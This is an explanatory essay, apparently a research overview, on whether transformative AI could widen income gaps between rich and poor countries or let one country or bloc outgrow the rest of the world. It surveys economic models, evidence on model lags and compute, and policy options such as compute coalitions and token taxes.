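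Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicted that poor countries would converge with rich ones, growing faster as capital flowed to them (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2026, *We Were Wrong About Convergence*). Capital normally earns more where it is scarce. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell explains this with hammers, which become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them. A country with many workers and few hammers therefore gains more from another hammer than a country that already has plenty.

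Full automation could remove this advantage. If machines need no workers, an additional machine can add as much to output in a rich country as in a poor one. A country's growth rate then depends largely on the share of output it reinvests. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and loses 10 cents of its value, and people invest 56 percent of output. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent a year.

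A poor country with equally productive machines could grow 23 percent a year by investing 66 percent of its output. It would need to do this for nearly 40 years to close a fivefold gap. Its people would have to save a larger share of their income than people who were several times richer. Foreign investors could pay for the machines instead, but they would own them and take much of the income the machines produced.

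Coefficient Giving thinks the gap would close again only if growth came mainly from ideas that poor countries can copy freely. For example, a country could copy the design of a factory or the formula for a drug at almost no cost, but it would still have to pay for the factory. Coefficient Giving hopes the gap will close but thinks governments and donors shouldn't count on it.

### Can AI make poor countries poorer?

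Late adopters always gain in Coefficient Giving's model, partly because it leaves out trade and investment between countries. When those are included, AI in rich countries can reduce incomes elsewhere.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models a rich region and a poor one. The rich region starts with 15 times the poor region's income per person, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. In the basic version, the regions differ only in overall productivity. Firms use workers, ordinary capital such as buildings, and "robots", which stand for every kind of automation, including software. The "AI revolution" is a doubling of the robots' productivity in both regions.

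The results depend on how easily robots can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker between the rich and poor regions equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. Better robots then help the rich region much more, because it has far more of them.

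Actual robot use follows a similar pattern. Across 43 countries in 2010, 10 percent higher manufacturing wages went with about 17 percent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker. But low wages don't rule out rapid adoption. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, mostly because of China.

When σ is 1, the two regions gain equally. When σ is 3, output per person eventually rises by about 39 percent in the rich region and by much less in the poor one. Before that, the poor region's output falls. Robots in the rich region earn such high returns that investors send their money there, and the poor region's stock of buildings and ordinary machines shrinks. This "uphill" flow of capital is the opposite of what Solow's model predicted. Wages fall in both regions at first, but they fall further and take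 longer to recover in the poor one.

People in the poor region who invested abroad earn interest. In the long run, this income lets the region consume more than it produces, although the gains go to people with savings. A government that stopped money from leaving would protect its economy from most of the temporary loss, but its people would miss almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

The loss can be permanent in a version of the model with two kinds of goods and two kinds of workers, where robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. The poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. As robots make those goods cheaper, the region's terms of trade get worse, meaning its exports buy fewer imports. If robots are close enough substitutes for unskilled workers, the region's output ends up lower than it was before the robots improved.

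That result depends on which workers AI replaces. Alonso and colleagues note that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of the poor region's goods would rise relative to the rich region's. AI that can write software but not sew shirts could therefore help shirt exporters until robots could sew. The model also covers a single doubling of robot productivity, a much smaller change than full automation, and leaves out migration and the spread of new ideas from rich countries to poor ones.

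*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how a country can lose while the world as a whole gains. If AI raised world output from 100 to 120 but lowered the share going to ordinary labour from 60 percent to 45 percent, labour's income would fall from 60 to 54. A country that owns little capital and relies on income from labour would become poorer, even though there would be enough output to make everyone richer.

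Whether workers recover in the long run depends on what is scarce besides labour. Better technology encourages people to build more capital, and if labour is the only thing an economy cannot produce more of, Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages normally rise in the end. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take all the gains and more, leaving workers permanently worse off.

### The end of the low-wage export route?

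According to Korinek and Stiglitz, the one enormously successful model of development over the past fifty years has been exporting manufactured goods, as South Korea and China did. They recall that advisers once told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which it was already good at. The government chose industry instead because it wanted the country to become good at something more valuable.

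Low-wage export industries provided jobs, tax revenue and the foreign currency to buy better machines, and people working in them learned how to run modern firms. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), assembly workers learned precision manufacturing, supervisors learned quality control, and many of them later left to start businesses or train others. A factory run by robots could export just as much while training very few people.

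AI could also remove the wage advantage that brought factories to poor countries. Suppose a garment worker earns $3 a day in a poor country and $150 in the United States. An employer saves $147 a day by hiring in the poor country, easily enough to cover shipping and delays. If a robot in the United States can do the same work for $10 a day, hiring in the poor country saves only $7, and the employer might prefer a factory near its customers.

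The robot also limits how much the worker in the poor country can earn. No employer will pay much more than $10 a day for work that a robot does for $10. If the robot's cost halves every three years, so does the limit. The country might keep its garment industry for a long time, but the industry would no longer raise wages or provide much money to invest in the next industry.

Many governments had hoped to skip manufacturing and export services instead. Kenya, for example, wants to create a million jobs in five years in call centres and other outsourced office work. But AI could automate this work sooner than manufacturing, because automating it requires no robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies will have less reason to send labour-intensive services abroad if automating them at home becomes cheaper.

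Growing by exporting manufactured goods was already getting harder before modern AI. Manufacturing's share of employment has been falling worldwide, and many countries are losing factory jobs while still much poorer than South Korea was when it lost them. AI Frontiers acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. Its most alarming figure is a prediction by some experts that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years.

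The damage would also vary among developing countries. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may already have changed enough to be among the winners. A country with ports, suppliers and experienced factory managers could use AI to improve its existing industries even if its wages no longer mattered much, while a country without these assets would lose the cheapest way to acquire them.

### Reasons for more optimism

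Several possible developments could help poor countries catch up sooner than these arguments suggest.

Rapid growth at the frontier would need enormous amounts of material, including metals for robots, data centres and power lines. Many of the deposits are in poor countries. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, if machines can fully replace workers while natural resources stay scarce, the long-run gains from higher productivity all go to the owners of the resources. A country with the right minerals could then become very rich without automating much itself.

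But AI might find ways to use fewer resources, which would reduce the price of some exports. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare-earth metals. Minerals are unevenly distributed, so a mining boom would help some poor countries much more than others. Rich tourists could bring money to more places, since many people will presumably still want to visit real beaches and old cities. Coefficient Giving expects demand for both minerals and tourism to grow, but thinks the opportunities will be narrow.

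If AI supplied the expertise that poor countries lack, using machines there would become cheaper and the lag would shrink. Coefficient Giving doubts that expertise alone would outweigh low wages, expensive loans and unreliable electricity, but even a partial reduction in the lag could make a very large difference. In its formula, halving a country's cost disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold would shorten the lag by three years, which under the central assumptions would eventually raise the country's income by about 60 percent.

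Strong unions and regulators might also slow automation in rich countries, while governments with weaker enforcement let it go ahead. Coefficient Giving replies that competition among the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules, and that Gulf states or richer middle-income countries would be better placed than the poorest ones to take advantage of any delay. If rules in rich countries shortened the lag, they would do so mostly by delaying automation there, which wouldn't by itself make poor countries richer.

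The strongest case for optimism is that much physical work may still require people for a long time. AI would then automate office work in rich countries while factories everywhere still needed workers. Poor countries have many young workers, who could make goods for richer customers abroad. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main argument becomes much less important if robots can't do most physical work. But many physical jobs, such as building houses and caring for the elderly, have to be done where the customers live. Poor countries could earn money from rich countries' demand for that work only if their people could migrate.

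### What if followers never finish?

All the calculations with a fixed lag assume that poor countries eventually automate as much as rich ones. Andersen objected to this assumption in his comments to Coefficient Giving, pointing out that many countries never finished earlier technological transitions. Large parts of the world still lack reliable electricity or make little productive use of computers, generations after these technologies became common in rich countries. He thinks losing the export route could make unfinished transitions even more likely.

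The evidence on productivity supports him. The average wait to leave the bottom group is 44 years. At the rates Imam and Temple observed between 1960 and 2015, a country would take an average of 242 years to move from the bottom group to the top one, which is much too long to describe as a ten-year delay.

Coefficient Giving agrees that a pure lag is probably too optimistic. It suggests modeling Andersen's point as a lower cap on automation or a lower final growth rate in poor countries. It kept the simpler assumption partly because the alternative would only strengthen its argument that faster adoption matters.

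But the gap may not close if followers can't automate as much of their economies as the frontier does. Suppose the frontier automates completely and grows at 18 percent, while a follower stops at three-quarters automation and grows at 12.1 percent. The income ratio would then double about every 12 years for as long as those growth rates lasted, and shortening the initial lag wouldn't stop it. The follower might do even worse than this. Latham-Proença notes that growth might not stay high in a partly automated economy, because the remaining human tasks would hold it back.

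History may be a poor guide if adopting AI is far more profitable than adopting tractors or telephones was. Firms that were slow to adopt past technologies because they had little to gain should move faster when the profits are much larger. Higher profits would do less to speed adoption at a company that has no reliable electricity or can't get dollars to pay for imports. Even with higher profits, such a company might have to wait for robots, because firms in high-wage countries save more with each robot and can outbid it.

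## Could one country or bloc pull ahead for good?

Rich countries could fall behind too. If growth at the frontier keeps accelerating, the country that leads in AI might outgrow the others until it produces almost everything the world makes.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. The obvious route to such an advantage is military. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes an economic route, in which the leader grows faster than everyone else without having to attack anyone or break an international norm. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

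### When bigger economies grow faster

American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both countries kept growing at the same steady rate, it always would be.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising. Davidson expects it after AGI because countries could then turn output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, and that labour would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. To illustrate the argument, he uses the equation

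Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years that have passed and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and that k is 0.01:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
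|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49.5 | 200 | 200% | 1.98 | 2.0% | 101 |

By the last row, the larger economy produces 99 percent of the total. The equation gives it infinite output at year 50, so the equation can only describe growth until the economy reaches a physical limit.

The smaller economy in this example takes exactly the same path as the larger one 50 years later, as a follower with a very long lag would in Coefficient Giving's "singularity" scenario.

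### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade can draw on each other's output, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total above half.

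Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is already 25 percent, so it can't rise eightfold. But if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of their output to about 2.7 times as much, a share of 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

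Davidson then considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs. Without Dutch lithography machines, for example, the United States would have to work out how to build its own. He replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader with the same share of world output as before. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

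This reply assumes everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries, which include the main makers of chips, memory and lithography machines, lose only one-third. The leader's output falls from 60 to 20, and theirs falls from 40 to about 27. The other countries would then be the larger bloc and, by Davidson's argument, would outgrow the leader.

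### Could the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson worries most about the objection that copying is easier than inventing, as Japan's and China's rapid growth showed. The leader would have to keep making discoveries while everyone else copied them.

Keeping secrets might be extremely hard. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

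Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. AI that does mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build robots in German factories, and the robots then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer.

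He suggests two ways a government might make such an effort. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the state and try to dominate the world economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

A bloc might hesitate to pull ahead because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can leave the other 25 behind, and partners who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson doesn't find this objection very strong. A common ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government can stop regions from breaking away.

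He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, thinks the leader would need much less effort. He argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Suppose engineers need a year to copy a foreign machine. If the leader's technology is advancing 100 times faster than normal, the finished copy will be out of date by the equivalent of a century of ordinary progress. Leaks would also become rarer as AI replaced the employees who might talk.

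Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that AI which speeds up invention should also speed up copying. But he conceded that if a follower's AI was six months behind during a burst of rapid self-improvement, it might be too slow to help. He thought the follower could still recover if the burst ended years before the world had built all the robots and factories that the new technology made possible. Kokotajlo expects the burst and the industrial build-out to overlap, so that the leader would own most of the world's useful industry before its rivals had comparable AI.

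They therefore disagree largely about how fast robots and factories can multiply. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, the world's stock of physical capital could double in about a year. At that rate, a country with 25 percent of the world's capital and a six-month lead would grow from 25 units to about 35 while everyone else stayed at 75. If capital doubled every month, the country would reach 1,600 units in those six months.

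Davidson does a similar calculation for a single company. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely but "strikingly plausible", partly because a company would find it easier than a country to avoid trades that help its rivals.

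### Would the lead be permanent?

Outgrowing the rest of the world would not by itself keep a country ahead forever. When the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up, as they do in Coefficient Giving's "fade" scenario.

Davidson thinks resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might claim 90 percent of that energy, and its rivals could not catch up by copying technology. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources. Its lead would then last but not grow, unless the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

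### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

A lead could also grow without the kind of acceleration Davidson describes. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for RAND, models competition between two blocs. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance in time for it to matter. Sytsma stresses that such an advantage need not be permanent and does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

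The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is (the technology gap, x), how much of their economies' work it does (the deployment gap, z), and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year according to

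dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The two λ terms show what each gap does if left alone. A negative value means that it shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves when people use it more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps still grow whenever

β × ρ > λx × λz

In other words, learning from use has to outweigh the natural decay of the lead.

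In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λ terms are −0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the gaps close. In the "development flywheel" example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the gaps grow, even though the follower copies quickly and the technology doesn't improve itself.

The flywheel widens a lead very quickly as long as hardware is plentiful. The ratio of the leader's income to its rival's squares about once a year. A leader that was 10 percent richer than its rival would be 21 percent richer after one year, more than twice as rich after three and over 400 times as rich after six.

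A shortage of chips or electricity slows this down but doesn't necessarily stop it, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, run more AI, learn from the results and earn still more. With the flywheel's values, and if investment adjusts quickly, the ratio would then square about every four and a half years.

These enormous gaps depend partly on the assumption that copying closes the same fraction of a gap each year, whatever its size. Sytsma notes that if copying closed a larger fraction of the gap as the follower fell further behind, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

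A lead can also reinforce itself if λx is positive. The leader's better AI then does better AI research, which widens the technology gap further. Researchers call a strong version of this process an intelligence explosion.

### How often does the gap run away?

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. Sytsma assumed that investment responds quickly to new opportunities in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

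Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, while 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a gap that large. The remaining runs diverged much more slowly, with the leader only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often it grew.

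Technology was self-improving (λx was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In nearly all the others, the gap depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. The flywheel alone produced only two such gaps, because a hardware shortage usually limited deployment first.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is positive. Any positive value makes the gap grow in this model, so most runs were certain to diverge.

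In Sytsma's runs, the chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on whether λx is positive, meaning that technology improves itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. Someone who put the chance of self-improving technology at 10 percent, and accepted all the other ranges, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent, compared with 51 percent across all the runs.

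The top of the range is also largely a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement would affect technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader instead of spreading. The last two figures have an especially large effect on the estimate, and there is no good way yet to measure the last one.

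Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the gap from reaching a hundredfold by year 20:

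| Follower's policy | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped. When the technology improved itself, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early enough. The right-hand column is less certain because it is based on only about 80 runs.

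It's also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader anything. The follower would need to control something the leader couldn't make or buy elsewhere, as the Netherlands now controls the most advanced lithography machines. A leader that much richer could afford to build its own supply chain, and might well have done so by then.

The model leaves out alliances, trade in goods and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It also has only two blocs, so it is more useful for thinking about the United States and China than about Kenya or Peru. A country outside both blocs might do well if it could buy AI from either, and badly if each bloc sold only to its allies.

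### Is the leaders' advantage growing now?

The strongest evidence against a runaway lead is that other developers keep catching up with the best public models within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

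The lag shows no obvious trend since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). But Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

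All these figures probably understate the lead. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

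If the official is right, China's lag is short partly because American companies sell access to their best models. Those companies could keep the models for their own use or get better at detecting customers who copy them. Either step would be a small version of the effort that Davidson thinks a leader would need, and the lag would then show how well Chinese developers could keep up without copying American models.

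There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

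The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to all research. METR later asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study also requires judgment, and the need for it could limit an AI company's progress once the more routine work is automated.

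In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the finding made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling of speed shows that large gains are possible despite a shortage of computing power for experiments, though the shortage could still limit progress later.

Even a real intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily make λx positive. The leader's AI would have to speed up its research more than rivals' AI speeds up theirs, and by enough to outweigh copying. If Chinese developers use AI in their own research and learn from American models, both countries could accelerate together. METR studied one company, so its finding can't show whether this is happening.

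But if AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, a model three months behind is missing progress that once took six months. This is Kokotajlo's argument on a small scale, and measuring the lag only in days would miss the effect.

The United States has a much larger lead over China in hardware than in models. A Chinese company with a model three months behind the frontier can run far fewer copies of it, and if AI came to do most work, the shortage of hardware could hold back China's economy more than the gap in model quality. The leader could then use its extra income to buy more hardware. In Sytsma's simulations, a lead that grew this way took longer to become extreme than one based on self-improving technology, and was much easier for the follower to stop.

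## What could narrow the gap between leading and lagging countries?

In Sytsma's simulations, followers rarely stopped a leader whose technology improved itself. Most proposals for narrowing the gap are meant to help lagging countries rather than stop the leader. Some would speed up adoption or widen access to models and compute. Others would give these countries part of the income from AI through taxes, ownership or transfers from richer countries.

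### Faster adoption

Cutting a poor country's lag by three years would eventually raise its income by about 60 percent under Coefficient Giving's central assumptions. One way to shorten the lag is to fix whatever makes AI hard to use. A rural clinic can't do much with even a cheap AI doctor unless it has steady power, patient records that software can read, and nurses who know when to act on the AI's advice.

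A government can start on all of this without permission from abroad, although the poorest need lenders or donors to pay for it. Power stations and schools would be useful even if transformative AI never arrives.

But these investments may not address what holds a country back most. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that AI is best suited to problems such as tropical disease and poor weather forecasts, while weak institutions and the loss of low-wage exports as a path to development may matter more for long-run growth. It gives the example of M-Pesa, a mobile-money service in East Africa that reduced poverty and helped families through bad years, but the evidence that it raised national productivity is much weaker.

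Digital records can also help a bad government. Better tax software won't make officials collect money from powerful people they prefer to leave alone, but the same data could help police track protesters. Rethink Priorities wants funders to check, before paying for such tools, that a government has the political will to use them well. That seems sensible, but it would leave out many people in the worst-governed countries.

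### Access to models and compute

Open-weight models are the way to narrow the gap that requires the least agreement, because once a country has its own copy, no foreign company can switch it off. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the most capable models available to the public.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that followers will stay so close. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that followers keep up partly by watching what the leaders build and training on the outputs of their models. He expects the lag to grow as American companies restrict their best models and pull further ahead in compute. He also thinks the US government would dislike an allied project to release models four months behind the frontier, because it would give terrorists every dangerous capability after a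 four-month delay and leave American companies only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

A longer lag would hurt some countries more than others. A year-old model may be good enough for a village school but not for a drug company competing with American rivals.

Countries could also share the work of building data centres. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), proposes a loose network of democracies led by the United States. Possible partners include Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India. The partners would speed up approval of one another's investments and might get preferential access to American chips. Together with the United States, they generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

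The report's main advice to partners is to build faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and grid connections over subsidies because, in their financial model, getting power early matters more than getting it cheaply. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. New data centres in the United Kingdom typically wait five to seven years for a grid connection.

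They acknowledge that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, for example, would still be largely a foreign operation, and that its models would become outdated without updates from their developer. But a country with even a few percent of the world's compute might gain some leverage by threatening to switch it off.

The coalition can't work without the consent of the US government, which controls exports of the chips. It would also narrow the gap between the United States and its allies more than the gap between rich and poor countries, because India is the only possible partner with a low average income.

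### Leicht's advice to countries without frontier models

Leicht thinks most countries will by default take on AI's risks and miss its benefits. Their companies would face AI-assisted cyberattacks and their workers would lose jobs, but the profits and the best models would be elsewhere. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Europeans would still get better and cheaper products. Leicht agreed that they might be richer than before, but he worries more about their bargaining power. If the United States could cut off a country's access to AI without much harm to itself, that country would find it hard to refuse a demand for land, minerals or a military base.

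One proposal is for lagging countries to trade compute for access to AI models. A country would offer to get a gigawatt of data centres running within one or two years. In return, an AI company would promise in writing that any model it sells in the United States would also be on sale in that country.

Leicht would make these deals with companies because the US government tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. In December 2025, it brought up food standards during technology talks with the United Kingdom. A company that had invested billions abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

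Reed doubted that lobbying would help much in a crisis. He pointed to US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, a model that was unavailable in every market when the two spoke in June 2026. Leicht replied that Americans had lost access too, so the controls wouldn't have broken a promise of equal treatment. He thinks a model safe enough to sell to every American business will rarely be too dangerous to sell to an ally.

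The chip rule of November 2026 gives Reed some support. Washington restricted Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia even though they were large, but it cited the risk that the chips would reach China.

Leicht also advises governments to hold on to anything that AI companies will need and can't easily replace. Examples include Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, and factories that can quickly try out an AI's designs and send back data on how well they worked. He wants governments to screen foreign takeovers, because buyers may understand the future value of a robotics plant better than its owners do. He also wants owners to modernise their plants, because American companies may otherwise find it easier to build new ones at home.

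This advice is much more useful to Germany than to Malawi, which has few such factories to protect. Even a strong asset could lose its value if AI and robots became able to reproduce it. Selling what machines can't make also has limits. Leicht notes that tourism rarely exceeds a tenth of GDP, even in countries famous for it.

Leicht thinks the only sure protection is for allies to build a frontier model of their own, though he doesn't expect them to. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. The largest American technology companies will spend more than that, $670 billion, on data centres in 2026 alone, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The project would also need around 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and Washington could block their sale.

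### Why redistribution at home doesn't reach people abroad

If AI made the United States enormously rich, Congress could tax the owners of AI and pay every American a basic income. Nobody in Malawi would receive any of it. Malawians don't vote in American elections, and Malawi's government can't tax profits earned in California.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey ways to share the gains from AI. They conclude that once most income goes to the owners of machines, the most promising policies either give everyone some capital or tax capital to pay for a basic income.

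A lagging country has less to redistribute because foreigners own some of its machines and take the earnings home. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among the country's own people is the same whether foreigners or an autonomous AI keeps those earnings.

Suppose that robot factories in a lagging country earn $10 billion a year in profits and foreigners own 80 percent of them, so residents receive $2 billion. A 25 percent tax on all the profits would collect $2 billion from the foreign owners, and the country would keep $4 billion in total. But if the country rents AI that runs on chips in Ohio, it has no machines to tax and can only tax the purchase.

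### How would a token tax work?

Many AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a token tax, which would go to the customer's country, wherever the model runs.

Suppose a student in Nairobi spends $20 a month on tokens from an American company with chips in Ohio. If Kenya taxes tokens at 10 percent, the company owes Kenya $2 a month. The United States gets none of this tax, though it can still tax the company's profits. Many countries already collect value-added tax on foreign streaming services in a similar way.

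The company pays the tax, but it might raise the student's price to $22 to cover it. Money would then move from a Kenyan student to the Kenyan government, without narrowing the gap between countries. The tax takes money from the American company only if it absorbs some of the cost or loses sales. Irwin and colleagues say researchers still need to estimate how much of the tax companies would pass on, and warn that higher prices could drive away the poorest users.

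Leicht opposes token taxes because they discourage firms from adopting AI, which could leave those firms unable to compete. Irwin and colleagues would avoid most of this problem by taxing only final consumers, not businesses that use AI to produce something else. But exempting businesses could cost a government much of the tax's revenue. If Kenyan households spent $100 million a year on AI and Kenyan businesses spent $900 million, a 10 percent tax on households alone would raise $10 million, compared with $100 million if businesses paid it too.

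Providers could evade the tax by under-reporting tokens, especially the hidden ones a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its answers. Only the audits would work today, because the other two methods depend on techniques researchers haven't yet developed. Kenya might also struggle to make a cloud company in Ohio carry out the checks.

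Customers could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own chips, since nobody would bill them for tokens. To prevent this, governments would need a way to track large numbers of chips.

A powerful state could also force a weaker one to drop the tax. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs against those that kept them. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in regional groups, as the European Union did when it passed its AI Act despite American opposition. A group of African countries would have more influence than Kenya alone, but its market would be much smaller than the European Union's.

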